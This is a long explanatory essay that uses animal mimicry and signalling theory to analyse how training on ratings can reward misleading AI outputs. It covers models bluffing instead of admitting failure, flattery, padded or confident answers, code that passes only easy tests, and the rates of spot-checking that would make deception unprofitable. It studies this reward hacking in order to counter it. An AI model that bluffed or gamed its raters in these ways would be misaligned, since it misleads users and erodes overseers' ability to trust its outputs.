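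Suppose, as a simplification, that after one bad meal a bird avoids all look-alikes for 45 time steps, then eats every one it meets until the next bad meal. If it meets the model species in a fifth of the time steps, the eating phase lasts five steps on average, and look-alikes are in danger about 10% of the time. Doubling the density of the model species halves the eating phase and lowers the danger to about 5%. Doubling the number of mimics changes neither phase, because the bird learns nothing from mimics while it is avoiding them, and eating one doesn't end the eating phase.

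Honma and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments could not have revealed this because they kept the total number of prey constant. Every mimic the experimenters added replaced a member of the model species, so either the increase in mimics or the loss of models could have caused the extra attacks.

The simulation is compatible with the receiver's rule as long as b and c measure gains and losses relative to the other food the bird could have eaten. A mimic can be worth 0.8 and a member of the model species 0.2. If the bird's other food is also worth 0.8, eating a mimic gains it nothing, so b is zero and the limit is 100%. The bird should then avoid look-alikes however many of them are harmless. If its other food is worth only 0.4, then b is 0.4, c is 0.2, and the limit falls to 33%. A bird with this poorer alternative should attack look-alikes when more than 33% of them are mimics.

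The roles change again for a rater, whose bad experiences come from the mimic. A rater's trusting phases would shorten as the rater discovers more misleading outputs. Fangblennies fit this pattern. Cheney and Côté, in *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, found that fangblenny attacks succeeded more often where fangblennies were rarer relative to cleaner wrasses, as the ratio rule predicts. The attacks also succeeded more often on reefs with more potential victims, perhaps because each victim met fangblennies too seldom to learn. Similarly, an AI model with many millions of users may mislead each user too seldom for that user to learn.

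Fangblennies may not depend on luring fish, however. Johnson and Hull (2006), in *Interactions between fangblennies (Plagiotremus rhinorhynchus) and their potential victims*, found that only 7.4% of attacks succeeded on fish that were posing to be cleaned, compared with 71.6% of surprise attacks. They suggest that the resemblance mainly lets fangblennies hunt near adult cleaners. If so, the receiver that matters is the cleaner wrasse rather than the victim. Deception can also be rare for reasons other than the victims' wariness. The false cleanerfish, another cleaner mimic, eats mostly tubeworms off Okinawa, and according to *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins*, it turns to biting fins where such food is scarce. Its victims may meet few deceptive approaches because it has easier food available.

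### An output that admits failure

The discussion so far has assumed that a rater must either approve or reject everything that looks like good work. A model can also produce output that doesn't look like good work, such as a plain statement that it could not solve the problem.

Suppose a model faces 100 problems and can identify the 60 it can solve. It answers those correctly. On each of the other 40, it either reports failure or gives a wrong answer that the rater can't distinguish from a correct one. The model receives a reward of 1 for each approved answer and 0.3 for each reported failure. The rater's G is 1 and L is 4, so the limit is 20%.

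If the model bluffs on all 40 problems it fails to solve, 40% of the apparent solutions are wrong, and the rater should reject every one. The 60 correct answers then earn no reward either. Admitting failure then earns more than bluffing, so training makes admissions more common. Once fewer than 15 in 75 apparent solutions are bluffs, the rater does better by approving them, and bluffing again earns more than admitting failure. The model and the rater will tend to cycle around the point where the model bluffs on 15 problems and admits failure on 25.

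At that point, the rater approves only 30% of apparent solutions, because at any higher rate bluffing would earn more reward than admitting failure. The rater treats correct answers and bluffs the same way, so a correct answer also earns 0.3 on average. Admitting failure earns the same amount, so training no longer favors solving the problem. Bluffs make up only a fifth of apparent solutions, but they have removed most of the reward for correct ones.

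Raising the consolation reward to 0.8 lets the rater approve 80% of apparent solutions, so correct answers recover most of their reward. It does not reduce the number of bluffs in this example, because the rater's own gains and losses determine that number. Raising L to 9 does reduce it, from 15 to about 7.

The example assumes that the model can distinguish the problems it can solve from the rest. If it can't, correct and wrong answers come from a single disposition, as with the confident tone discussed earlier. Rejecting all its answers would then make the model attempt fewer problems, but the share of wrong answers among its attempts would stay the same.

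Mimics harm their model species in at least some conditions. The Mediterranean ant *Camponotus lateralis* is edible and resembles ants of the genus *Crematogaster*, which taste bad. Wagner, Kraker and colleagues (2026), in *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, placed both kinds of ants in a row of bowls and offered them to 25 wall lizards. The lizards ate 1.4 times as many of the bad-tasting ants from bowls close to the mimics as from bowls farther away. These lizards had not eaten for ten days and found only ants in the arena. In the simulation by Honma and colleagues, a scarcity of other prey also makes mimics harmful to the model species, so the two results agree better than they first seem to.

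Pairwise comparison makes it harder for a rater to withhold approval, because no verdict on two convincing solutions lowers the reward of both. As deception becomes common, its reward can fall only when one of the two outputs is an admission of failure and the rater is suspicious enough to prefer it.

All of these limits disappear if the receiver's approval never changes, as with a reward model that stays fixed during training. The bluff in the example then earns 1 each time, an admission earns 0.3, and training favors bluffing whether wrong answers make up 5% or 95% of the apparent solutions. Only other parts of the setup, such as the KL penalty in the earlier example, can then limit misleading outputs, and that limit doesn't depend on how much harm the outputs do.

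A human rater can behave the same way. If raters earn the same whether their judgments are right or wrong, L is zero for them, and the limit G/(G + L) is 100%. Their employer or the eventual user may have a lot to lose, but those losses affect training only if they change what the rater does. A developer who wants the limit to apply has to pass some of the loss on to the rater, for example by paying for accuracy on outputs already known to be correct or incorrect.

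### Why mimics can be imperfect

Most hoverflies would not fool an attentive person, and many don't look much like wasps. This puzzled biologists, since a better likeness ought to fool more birds. One possible explanation is that birds can't see the difference.

Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, studied mimicry with artificial insects. They scanned real flies and wasps, blended their shape, color, pattern and size by computer, and printed the results in plastic. Some blends were more wasp-like than any living hoverfly. In a wood near Cambridge, they fixed the models to the lids of small dishes that wild great tits could open. Dishes with a plain fly on the lid held a mealworm, and dishes with a wasp held nothing.

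On the first day, the birds opened dishes with flies on them and dishes with wasps on them equally often. After three weeks, 88% of the first dishes they opened had flies on them. The researchers then added blends of the two, all with food inside. After around ten days, the birds were opening every type of mimic before the wasps, even those that were 75% wasp. The great tits therefore had the eyesight and memory to recognise better mimics than nature has produced. A mistake did them very little harm, since a dish with a wasp on it was merely empty.

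If birds can see the difference but still avoid poor mimics, the explanation may lie in what a mistake costs them. The receiver's rule extends naturally to this case. Suppose some visible flaw is more common in mimics than in the model species. Attacking a look-alike with the flaw is worthwhile if

(share of mimics with the flaw) / (share of the model species with the flaw) > (1 − m) × c / (m × b)

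Suppose 10% of look-alikes are mimics. If a predator gains as much from eating a mimic (b) as it loses from attacking a defended animal (c), a flaw has to be more than 9 times as common in mimics as in defended animals to justify an attack. If c is four times b, the flaw has to be more than 36 times as common. A flaw can then be a fairly reliable sign of a mimic and still not justify an attack, so selection no longer removes it, an effect biologists call relaxed selection.

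Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested the idea on 30 people at a British university. The prey were small rectangles of blue and yellow pixels. Each pixel had a 50% chance of being blue in the model species, while in mimics the chance ranged from 20% to 80%. People gained a point for attacking a mimic and lost one for attacking a member of the model species. Each mistaken attack also set off a wristband, which gave some people a mild electric shock and others a vibration.

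People threatened with a shock avoided mimics that were less accurate. On average, the mimics they avoided were 5.6 percentage points further from an even mix of colors than those the vibration group avoided. They also took longer to attack anything that looked much like the model species. Both groups were good at avoiding the model species itself, and the difference between them was too small to be conclusive. The sample was small, at thirty people, but the main result is in the direction the rule predicts. An earlier experiment with great tits and bitter prey found a similar but statistically inconclusive effect on mimics.

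Higher stakes tighten selection on misleading outputs, whereas they relax it on hoverflies. Suppose 10% of the work that looks good is misleading. A rater with equal G and L should reject work with a particular flaw only if that flaw is more than 9 times as common in misleading work as in correct work. If L is four times G, the flaw only has to be more than 2.25 times as common. Paying raters to be careful should therefore remove crude deceptions quickly, and the misleading outputs that survive will look more like correct ones.

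*Mimicry in motion and morphology* lists several explanations for poor likenesses besides cost, including trade-offs with other needs and limits on what receivers perceive. Taylor and colleagues found evidence that receivers attend to some features much more than others. They trained chicks to expect food with a fly and none with a wasp, then varied color, size, shape and pattern separately. The chicks hesitated mainly over wasp colors and, to a lesser extent, wasp size, although the fly and the wasp differed in length by only 2 millimeters. Shape and pattern had weaker effects, so a mimic can be inaccurate in those features and still deceive.

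The programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were imperfect in a similar way, because training rewarded them only for passing the easiest tests. Selection improved only the feature that the receiver checked, so a program that passes simple tests but fails hard ones is a rather poor mimic of a working program to anyone who runs all the tests.

How close the likeness must be also depends on the receiver. Taylor and colleagues showed the printed insects to mantises and spiders that had learned from an unpleasant experience to avoid the wasp. Mantises treated a half-wasp as cautiously as a real one, while jumping spiders were that cautious only when the insect was 75% wasp. The great tits were harder to fool than either, although the tasks differed too much for an exact comparison. If a reward model distinguishes outputs less finely than people do, training can produce outputs that score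 well but look crude to a human reader, just as an insect hunted mainly by mantises could look unconvincing to a bird.

More variety can also make a discerning receiver less careful. In another of Taylor and colleagues' experiments, the mimics were blends and exaggerations of two wasp species. The birds strongly preferred the plain fly at first, but this preference weakened over about ten days. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the birds became less motivated to tell the mimics apart because it was so difficult. Mimics halfway between the two wasps gained no extra protection from resembling both, but with two wasps to resemble, more of the possible appearances were close to one of them. Good answers to an open question also come in many forms, so a misleading answer has many it could resemble.

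### Signals that exploit an existing preference

Some signals work without copying any model species. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Niko Tinbergen found that they peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands, which looks nothing like a gull. The rod is a supernormal stimulus, meaning that it triggers a stronger response than the natural object does. The chicks' preference evolved among real bills, so there was no selection against preferring objects redder or thinner than a real bill.

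A sensory trap exploits a response that is useful in some other setting. Females of the water mite *Neumania papillator* hunt by grabbing at the vibrations of small swimming crustaceans. A courting male trembles his legs at a similar frequency, and the female turns and often clutches him, especially if she is hungry, which gives him a chance to mate. The boundary between a sensory trap and mimicry is blurred here, since the vibrations resemble those of prey. But selection favors any male signal that triggers the grab, even if it isn't a faithful copy of a crustacean's vibrations.

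When these signals become more common, they affect the receiver differently from ordinary mimicry. The female's grabbing reflex is worth having because of all the prey it catches, so a few more trembling males hardly change its value. In the receiver's rule, m has to cover every time the receiver responds, including times that don't involve the exploiter.

This may be why a rater's trust in confident speakers persists. Suppose someone hears 50 confident statements a day from other people, of which 10% are wrong, and reads 5 from an AI model, of which 3 are wrong. Of the AI statements, 60% are misleading, far above a limit of 20%. But only 14.5% of all 55 statements are misleading, so a general habit of trusting confidence is still worthwhile. The habit fails this person only with the AI model, and it will change only if the person learns to treat the model separately. Confidence therefore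 fits the sensory trap well, because it does not copy any single correct answer and trusting it remains useful in conversation with people.

Length is harder to classify. Thorough answers tend to be long, so raters may approve of a padded answer because they mistake it for a thorough one. That would be mimicry. Approval should then peak at around the length of good answers, since a mimic does best by matching its model species, and it should drop when raters learn that the extra text adds nothing. If raters simply like more text, approval should keep rising beyond the length of any normal answer, as the chicks' pecking does with the banded rod, and telling raters that the extra text adds nothing should not reduce it.

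In the British experiments on political persuasion, chatbots that made more claims changed more minds, which weakly suggests that people prefer quantity. However, persuasion is not the same as approval, and more claims may persuade people because they contain more good arguments. A reward model could also have an exaggerated preference that no person shares. If it learned only from comparisons between answers of up to 500 words, and the longer answer usually won, it may go on giving higher scores to 2,000-word answers, even though no rater ever judged an answer that long.

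Flattery probably works in two ways at once. Praise for an essay is informative if the reader praises only good essays, and a model that praises every essay mimics such a reader. This effect should weaken as users discover that everyone gets the same praise. But praise is also pleasant, and the pleasure may not depend on a false belief about the essay, so it may persist even after users stop treating the praise as evidence of quality. Telling users beforehand that the model praises every essay would help separate the two effects, because any approval the praise still earned would come mostly from the pleasure of hearing it.

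## What keeps signals honest

A receiver can keep trusting a signal as long as few senders abuse it, but we still need to explain why so few do. A weak stag would gain by sounding strong, and a well-fed chick would gain by begging as though it were starving. Biologists have three main explanations for why signals stay honest. Sender and receiver may want the same outcome, cheating may do the sender more harm than good, or the signal may be impossible to fake.

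### Shared interests and signals that nobody can fake

Honest signaling is easy to explain when the sender and receiver have the same interests. The cells of one body exchange hormones without deceiving one another because they mostly live or die together. *Communication and Common Interest* notes that conflicts can arise even within a body and quickly become acute between separate organisms. If deception is common, receivers have no reason to respond to signals, and senders then have no reason to produce them.

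Training on ratings creates a shared interest between model and rater only where the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. If a rater catches every mistake in a sum, the answers that earn the most reward also serve the rater best. If the same rater cannot tell whether a quotation is real, the answer that earns the most reward may not be the one that serves the rater best. A model's reward can therefore match the rater's interest on some questions and conflict with it on others.

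Biologists call a signal an index if only honest senders can produce it. The calls of toads and stags are standard examples, because a small animal supposedly cannot make the sound of a large one. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, advise calling such a trait a putative index until someone has shown that dishonest senders cannot produce it.

A few AI outputs come close to being indices. If a model states that 8,633 is not a prime number because it equals 89 × 97, the reader can multiply the two numbers, and any false claim of this kind would fail that check. A formal proof that proof-checking software accepts is similar, although the software checks only the theorem as written, which may not be the one the user had in mind. Most answers contain nothing that can be checked this way, and a sentence such as "the bridge opened in 1913" looks the same whether or not the date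 is right.

### Zahavi's handicaps and Grafen's model

When senders could fake a signal and would gain by it, explanations of honesty usually involve cost. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail attracts females because it makes survival harder, so a male that survives with one must be of high quality. Zahavi extended this idea to signals in general and called it the handicap principle, writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

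Cost alone isn't enough, however, as the economist Michael Spence had already shown in a 1973 model of education. Suppose employers pay graduates $10,000 more than other applicants. A degree costs an able applicant $6,000 in fees, time and effort, and a less able one $15,000. Only the able applicant gets a degree, so employers can use degrees to tell the two apart even if the courses teach nothing useful. If a degree cost everyone $6,000, everyone would get one, and if it cost everyone $15,000, nobody would. Employers would learn nothing in either case. A signal separates honest senders from cheats when

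extra cost for honest senders < benefit of being believed < extra cost for cheats

The result is a separating equilibrium, in which different types of sender give different signals and neither sender nor receiver could do better by changing its behavior alone.

Differences in benefit can also keep signals honest. Loud begging may harm every chick equally, perhaps by attracting predators, but food is worth more to a hungry chick. If begging does 2 units of harm, and the food is worth 5 units to a hungry chick and 1 to a well-fed one, only the hungry chick gains by begging.

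In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen published a model of courtship in which both male quality and male display vary continuously. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, analyze a version in which a male's quality q lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If he displays at level s and females respond at level r, his payoff is

r^0.3 × q^s

Displaying lowers the second factor, and lowers it more for a poor male. Females do best to set r equal to the male's quality, which they must infer from his display. Working out each male's best choice gives an honest display of

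s = 0.3 × ln(ln 0.2 / ln q)

The worst male does not display at all, and the best displays at about 0.59. Displaying takes away 12% of the best male's payoff, but females respond to him so much better that he ends up 33% better off than if he had not displayed. If the worst male copied him, females would respond just as well, but displaying would take away 62% of his payoff. He would end up 42% worse off than if he had signaled honestly by not displaying.

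Grafen concluded that honesty "necessitates waste" and that Zahavi had been right about the handicap principle. Most biologists accepted this, and the principle became the leading explanation of honest signals.

### Honesty without waste

Lachmann and colleagues objected that the cost of cheating is what keeps males honest, so honest signals can cost almost nothing. In their simplest example, a male can display up to his true quality at no cost but dies if he goes beyond it, so every male displays his true quality and bears no cost. The penalty need not be so abrupt, since they also constructed a smooth cost function for Grafen's game that keeps every honest male's cost below 0.01. This requires the cost to rise steeply as soon as a male exaggerates.

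Such a cost is unlikely to come from a peacock's own body, but other animals can impose it. Male sparrows' black bibs reflect their fighting ability, though a large bib costs very little to grow. Lachmann and colleagues suggest that bibs stay honest because other sparrows attack males whose bibs exaggerate their strength. A rival can test a bib by starting a fight, but a peahen cannot check a male's genes before mating or punish him later if the chicks are sickly. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect cheap signals where interests coincide or receivers can verify a claim, and costly signals elsewhere. They call the sparrow example "somewhat contentious" and use it mainly to illustrate the logic.

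Penn and Számadó would abandon the handicap principle. They argue that Grafen's model never supported it, because the males in the model put only as much into display as it takes to attract females, which is investment rather than waste. The model instead fits Zahavi's 1977 suggestion that males adjust their displays to their condition because displaying harms males in poor condition more. The calculation above supports them on one point, that the size of a male's loss does not measure his quality, since a male of quality 0.5 loses 16% of his payoff by displaying honestly, more than the best male does.

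This dispute is partly about labels, since both sides agree that cheating must harm the sender more than it helps. But it also affects what biologists should measure. Many have measured how much energy an honest signal uses, which cannot show what keeps signals honest if honest signals can use little energy. To find out, an experimenter has to exaggerate a signal artificially and see what happens to the sender.

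Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, ran a test of this kind with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, the computer assigned the sender high or low quality, which the receiver could not see. The sender chose one of two symbols, and the receiver decided whether to hand over a prize. Every sender wanted the prize, which was worth 1,200 forints, but the receiver earned money only by giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one.

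The researchers varied how much more one symbol, the strong signal, cost than the other:

| Extra cost of the strong signal | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None for anyone | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for everyone | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

Only the last row meets the separating condition, and it is the only one where receivers clearly did better than chance. The researchers also varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the strong signal, sent it for free, or earned 100 forints by sending it. Honesty barely changed, at 60%, 57% and 59% respectively.

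The experiment is good evidence that honesty depends on the difference in costs. It is weaker evidence that honest signals can be free, because in all three versions of the last row, the weak signal would have left a high-quality sender 200 forints better off, not counting the prize. Those who earned 100 forints by sending the strong signal could have earned 300 by sending the weak one.

### Partly honest signals

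Signals can be informative even when cheating is too easy for the separating condition to hold. Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013) argue in *Between cheap and costly signals* that partly honest communication is at least as plausible an explanation of animal signals as costly signaling. Game theorists call partly honest communication a hybrid equilibrium because some senders mix honesty with cheating.

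For illustration, suppose 40 of 100 senders are of high quality. A receiver gains 1 by accepting one of them and loses 1 by accepting a low-quality sender. Being accepted is worth 1 to any sender, and the signal costs high-quality senders 0.1 and low-quality senders 0.2. If receivers believed every signal, everyone would send it, and receivers would then do better to ignore it. But there is a stable outcome in between:

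- All 40 high-quality senders signal, and so do 40 of the 60 low-quality ones.
- Receivers accept 20% of the senders that signal and none of the others.

Half of the signals are now honest, so a receiver neither gains nor loses on average by accepting one. A low-quality sender that signals has a 20% chance of gaining 1 but always loses 0.2, so it gains nothing on average by cheating more or less often. A high-quality sender gains 0.1 on average. A signal raises the chance that the sender is high-quality from 40% to 50%, and a sender that doesn't signal is certainly low-quality.

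If the cost to cheats rose from 0.2 to 0.6, receivers would accept 60% of signals, but there would still be 40 cheats. In this game, lowering the cost to cheats doesn't make signals less informative, but receivers act on them less often, and honest senders lose the most. The earlier example of a model that either bluffs or admits failure is also a hybrid equilibrium, in which the cost of cheating is the reward the model would have received for admitting failure.

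Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, used computer simulations to compare handicaps with partly honest signals in the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one individual decides whether to give up something valuable to another that may need it. Where both outcomes were possible, partly honest signals were far more likely to evolve than handicaps. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, found that relatives in the same game can also signal honestly at no cost, and that everyone does better this way than with the costly signals others had studied.

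People may fall short of full honesty for other reasons. In the Budapest experiment, the payoffs in the last row of the table allowed a fully honest outcome. Over 90% of low-quality senders chose the weak signal in the final rounds, but only about 65% of high-quality senders chose the strong one. Most of the errors came from high-quality senders who chose the weak signal, whereas in a hybrid equilibrium they come from low-quality senders who choose the strong one.

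### What a false answer costs a model

A language model needs no more computation to write a false sentence than a true one of the same length, so raters cannot use fluency to tell its false answers from its true ones. Fluency is a partial guide to accuracy in human writing, because someone who knows nothing about bridges will struggle to write two confident pages about them.

Training responds only to reward, so lost reward matters more than the computation an answer requires. To separate true answers from false ones, something has to lower the reward of the false ones in particular. The KL penalty described earlier doesn't do this reliably. It discourages outputs that the model seldom produced before training, so it can penalize an obscure truth more than a popular myth.

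Raters or developers therefore have to impose the penalty themselves, as sparrows do. Lachmann and colleagues use an imaginary language of six words to show that the penalty must apply to whole statements. A man asks a relative for food by naming an item ("goat", "rabbit" or "apple") and a number ("one", "two" or "three"). To stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two, the word "two" would have to carry a large penalty, but that would also stop anyone from asking for two apples. Only the listener, who understands the whole request, can attach the right penalty to it.

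Penalizing words such as "certainly" changes a model's style but does not make its confidence more informative, because the penalty applies to true and false answers alike. To make confidence more informative, a developer has to base the penalty on whether the claim is correct, which requires someone to check it.

Checking every output is usually too expensive, but it may not be necessary. Let A be the reward for undetected deception, F the penalty for detected deception and p the probability of a check. If the honest alternative earns nothing, deception earns less than honesty when

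(1 − p) × A − p × F < 0

which is the same as

p > A / (A + F)

If undetected deception earns a reward A of 1 and failing a check brings a penalty F of 4, randomly checking more than 20% of outputs makes deception unprofitable. Raising F to 9 lowers that threshold to 10%, and raising it to 99 lowers it to 1%. If a failed check only withholds the reward, F is zero, and deception does no worse than honesty even when every output is checked. Rewarding honesty also lowers the threshold. If admitting failure earns 0.3 and F is 4, checking more than 14% of outputs is enough.

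All of this assumes that a check always finds the deception. If it finds only half of the cases, the developer must check 40% of outputs instead of 20%. If it finds fewer than a fifth, even checking every output is not enough. The faulty programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues would have been hard to deter because raters' tests often missed the errors.

Rare checks with huge penalties work badly in training, even though they look attractive in the formula. Reading about a fine may deter a person, but a model that doesn't represent the threat changes only after training has applied the penalty. With checks on 1% of outputs, a batch of 100 deceptive outputs has a 37% chance of going entirely unchecked, in which case training on it would reinforce the deception 100 times. With checks on 25% of outputs and a penalty of 4, almost every batch of 100 deceptive outputs would contain about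 25 penalties.

Mistaken checks can also penalize honest signals. Lachmann and colleagues point out that if sparrows often misread one another's bibs, even honest males get into harmful fights. Similarly, a checker that wrongly fails true answers to difficult questions would train a model to avoid those questions or to give the answers the checker accepts.

Someone must also have a reason to keep checking. In the earlier example, a rater loses 4 by approving bad work and 0.2 by checking, so checking is worthwhile only while more than 5% of apparently good outputs are misleading. A rater who follows this rule stops checking once deception becomes rarer than that, which makes deception advantageous again. With A at 1 and F at 4, the two sides tend to cycle around a point where 5% of these outputs are misleading and the rater checks 20% of them. This is another partly honest equilibrium. A larger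 penalty for the model would reduce the checking but not the deception. To go below 5%, a developer would have to reduce the rater's loss from each check, increase the rater's loss from mistakes, or keep checking more than 20% of outputs even if the checks found little. Lachmann and colleagues leave open a similar question about why animals that punish cheats keep doing so.

### When AI made tailored letters cheap

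Freelancer.com, a large website where people bid for short jobs, provided a real test of what happens when a signal becomes easy to produce. Bids there usually include a brief letter. Tailoring a letter to a particular job took effort, so tailored letters distinguished serious applicants from those who sent the same text everywhere. In April 2023, the site gave members on its higher-priced plans, who sent most of the applications, a tool that wrote a tailored letter at a click. Employers could not see who had used it.

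People chose to send these letters, and no model was trained on employers' responses to them. A tailored letter can also be entirely true. The studies therefore test whether a signal loses its value when the effort of producing it no longer distinguishes senders, not whether training produces deception.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the site and used a language model to score how well each letter fitted the job. Before AI writing tools became common, scoring one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored letters, which reflected effort, because effort predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. Afterward, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion. Among letters written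 with the site's AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) examined more than 5 million applications for programming and marketing jobs on the same site. Using the tool increased a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it helped weak writers most. The link between tailoring and callbacks (contact from the employer) weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Applicants who wrote their own letters lost part of the benefit of tailoring because employers could not reliably tell their letters from those written with the tool.

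Employers turned to evidence that was harder to imitate. In deciding on callbacks, they gave 22% more weight to an applicant's reputation score, which summarizes past work and reviews on the site. The value of tailoring fell 51% among employers who had hired on the site before and 29% among the rest, though Cui and colleagues could not establish that learning from past hires was the reason for the difference.

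Reputation may be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that observable characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the variation in applicants' ability, and even an able newcomer has no reputation. When they simulated the pre-AI market without letters, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14% more. Employers were hardly affected, because the weaker workers they hired were also cheaper. If that is right, honest senders bear most of the loss when a signal fails, and receivers have little incentive to repair it.

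These percentages come from a simulation, in which wages were 5% lower. In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. But their data end five months after the tool appeared, and letters still had about half of their former influence on callbacks.

*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. But on Freelancer.com such letters lost influence, perhaps because employers there found them harder to identify.

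Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright show in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on whether experts or non-experts gain more from it. Suppose experts' applications score 70 on average and non-experts' score 50. If AI adds 5 points to experts' scores and 20 to non-experts', the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. If it instead adds 25 points to experts' scores and 5 to non-experts', the gap grows to 40, and an employer should want every applicant to use AI.

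In their experiments, the gap shrank. People with a background in data science or consulting wrote one pitch for a job in their own field and one for a job in the other, and some then revised their pitches with ChatGPT. Recruiters, who knew which candidates had access to it, tried to identify the experts. Access reduced the recruiters' accuracy by 4 to 9%, because the non-experts' pitches improved a lot and the experts' only a little. The results were similar when people with investing experience judged pitches for new businesses.

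Cowgill discussed these results on a podcast with Benzell and Fradkin, in an episode also titled *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. Fradkin doubted that the size of the effect would carry over to real hiring, since the candidates were online survey participants, not actual job applicants. Cowgill accepted that the study was a proof of concept. He suggested that AI often blurs differences between candidates because good candidates already score near the maximum on many tests, so only the others have much room to improve. On a more open-ended task, such as analyzing a dataset or making a picture, experts may know how to get much more out of the same tool. Raters could likewise distinguish a capable AI model from one that only writes well by setting problems on which good prose alone earns few points.

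## How receivers adapt to deception, and why they sometimes do not

When a signal stops being reliable, receivers can turn to other evidence, as employers on Freelancer.com turned to work histories. They can also get better at recognizing the deception. Biologists call this improvement a counter-adaptation, and it can come from learning within a lifetime or from evolution over generations. Much of the best evidence comes from birds that are tricked into raising other birds' young. Some throw out nearly every foreign egg, while others throw out few or none.

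### Cuckoos and their hosts

A brood parasite lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the owners, its hosts, to raise the chicks. Many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong, which favors parasites whose eggs resemble the hosts' own. The host is then both the receiver and the model species, so it can either get better at telling eggs apart or evolve eggs that are harder to copy. A bird that hunts hoverflies, which mimic wasps, can only get better at telling the insects apart, because it has no influence over what wasps look like.

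Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared how three species of small Zambian warbler defend themselves against the cuckoo finch, a parasite whose chicks usually outcompete all the host's young. The researchers put eggs from other nests of the same species into the warblers' nests and recorded which ones the owners removed. Tawny-flanked prinias, whose eggs differ most from one female to another, rejected only eggs that were very different from their own, while red-faced cisticolas, whose eggs differ least, noticed much smaller differences. When the researchers simulated cuckoo finches laying in random nests, varied eggs and finer discrimination protected the hosts about equally well.

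An egg pattern that is distinctive of one female works like a signature. It is most useful when her eggs look alike and differ from other females' eggs. Uniform eggs make it easier for her to spot a foreign egg and less likely that she will throw out one of her own. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, examined 25 species of African warblers and weavers and found that, among parasitized species, those with more uniform clutches had less distinctive combinations of color and pattern. One good defense apparently weakens selection for the other, because few parasites get past it.

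Signatures can work even against an almost perfect forgery. African cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo, the bird that steals food by giving false alarms. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests in Zambia. The average cuckoo egg and the average drongo egg should look the same color to a drongo. A statistical test based on color and pattern correctly identified only 65% of cuckoo eggs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

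Lund and colleagues then swapped eggs between drongo nests 114 times, mostly choosing eggs that looked similar, and the drongos rejected 76 of them. The overall difference in pattern between the new egg and the owner's best predicted rejection, and the drongos did not rely on any single feature. The researchers used this result to simulate placing real cuckoo eggs in random drongo nests, and estimated that drongos would reject 93.7% of them. The estimate fell to 35.9% when they assumed that all drongos laid one average type of egg and all cuckoos laid another. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample included only 28 cuckoo eggs, but the difference between them is large.

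A simplified example shows how a near-perfect forgery can fail so often. Suppose drongo and cuckoo eggs came in the same ten types, all equally common. The two species' eggs would be indistinguishable as a group. But a cuckoo laying in a random nest would match the owner's eggs only one time in ten, and the owner could reject the egg the other nine times. With 16 types, the rejection rate would be about 94%, close to the estimate for real drongos.

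Raters do not write the good answers themselves, so they cannot put signatures on them, but they can apply the same principle by making their checks hard to predict. Wen and colleagues' experiment rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and one program passed only about a third of all its tests. That program would have passed two randomly drawn tests only about one time in ten.

### The acceptance rule

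An egg's appearance is evidence of who laid it. What a host should do with that evidence also depends on how common foreign eggs are and what each kind of mistake costs. Let m be the share of foreign eggs, G what the host gains by keeping an egg of its own, and L what it loses by keeping a foreign one. The likelihood ratio for an egg is

(chance that one of the host's own eggs looks like this) / (chance that a foreign egg looks like this)

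By Bayes' rule, the odds that the egg is the host's own equal this ratio times (1 − m)/m. Keeping the egg is worthwhile if those odds times G exceed L, which gives the rule

likelihood ratio > m × L / ((1 − m) × G)

The same rule applies to a rater, with good work in place of the host's own eggs and misleading work in place of foreign ones. If good and misleading work look exactly alike, the ratio is 1, and the rule reduces to the simpler limit on m given earlier for raters.

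Suppose a foreign chick would destroy a brood of three, so that L is 3 and G is 1:

| Share of foreign eggs | Keep an egg if its likelihood ratio exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 3 |

When only 1% of eggs are foreign, a host should keep an egg even if its appearance is 30 times as common among foreign eggs as among the host's own. When half are foreign, the host should keep an egg only if its appearance is more than three times as common among the host's own eggs as among foreign ones.

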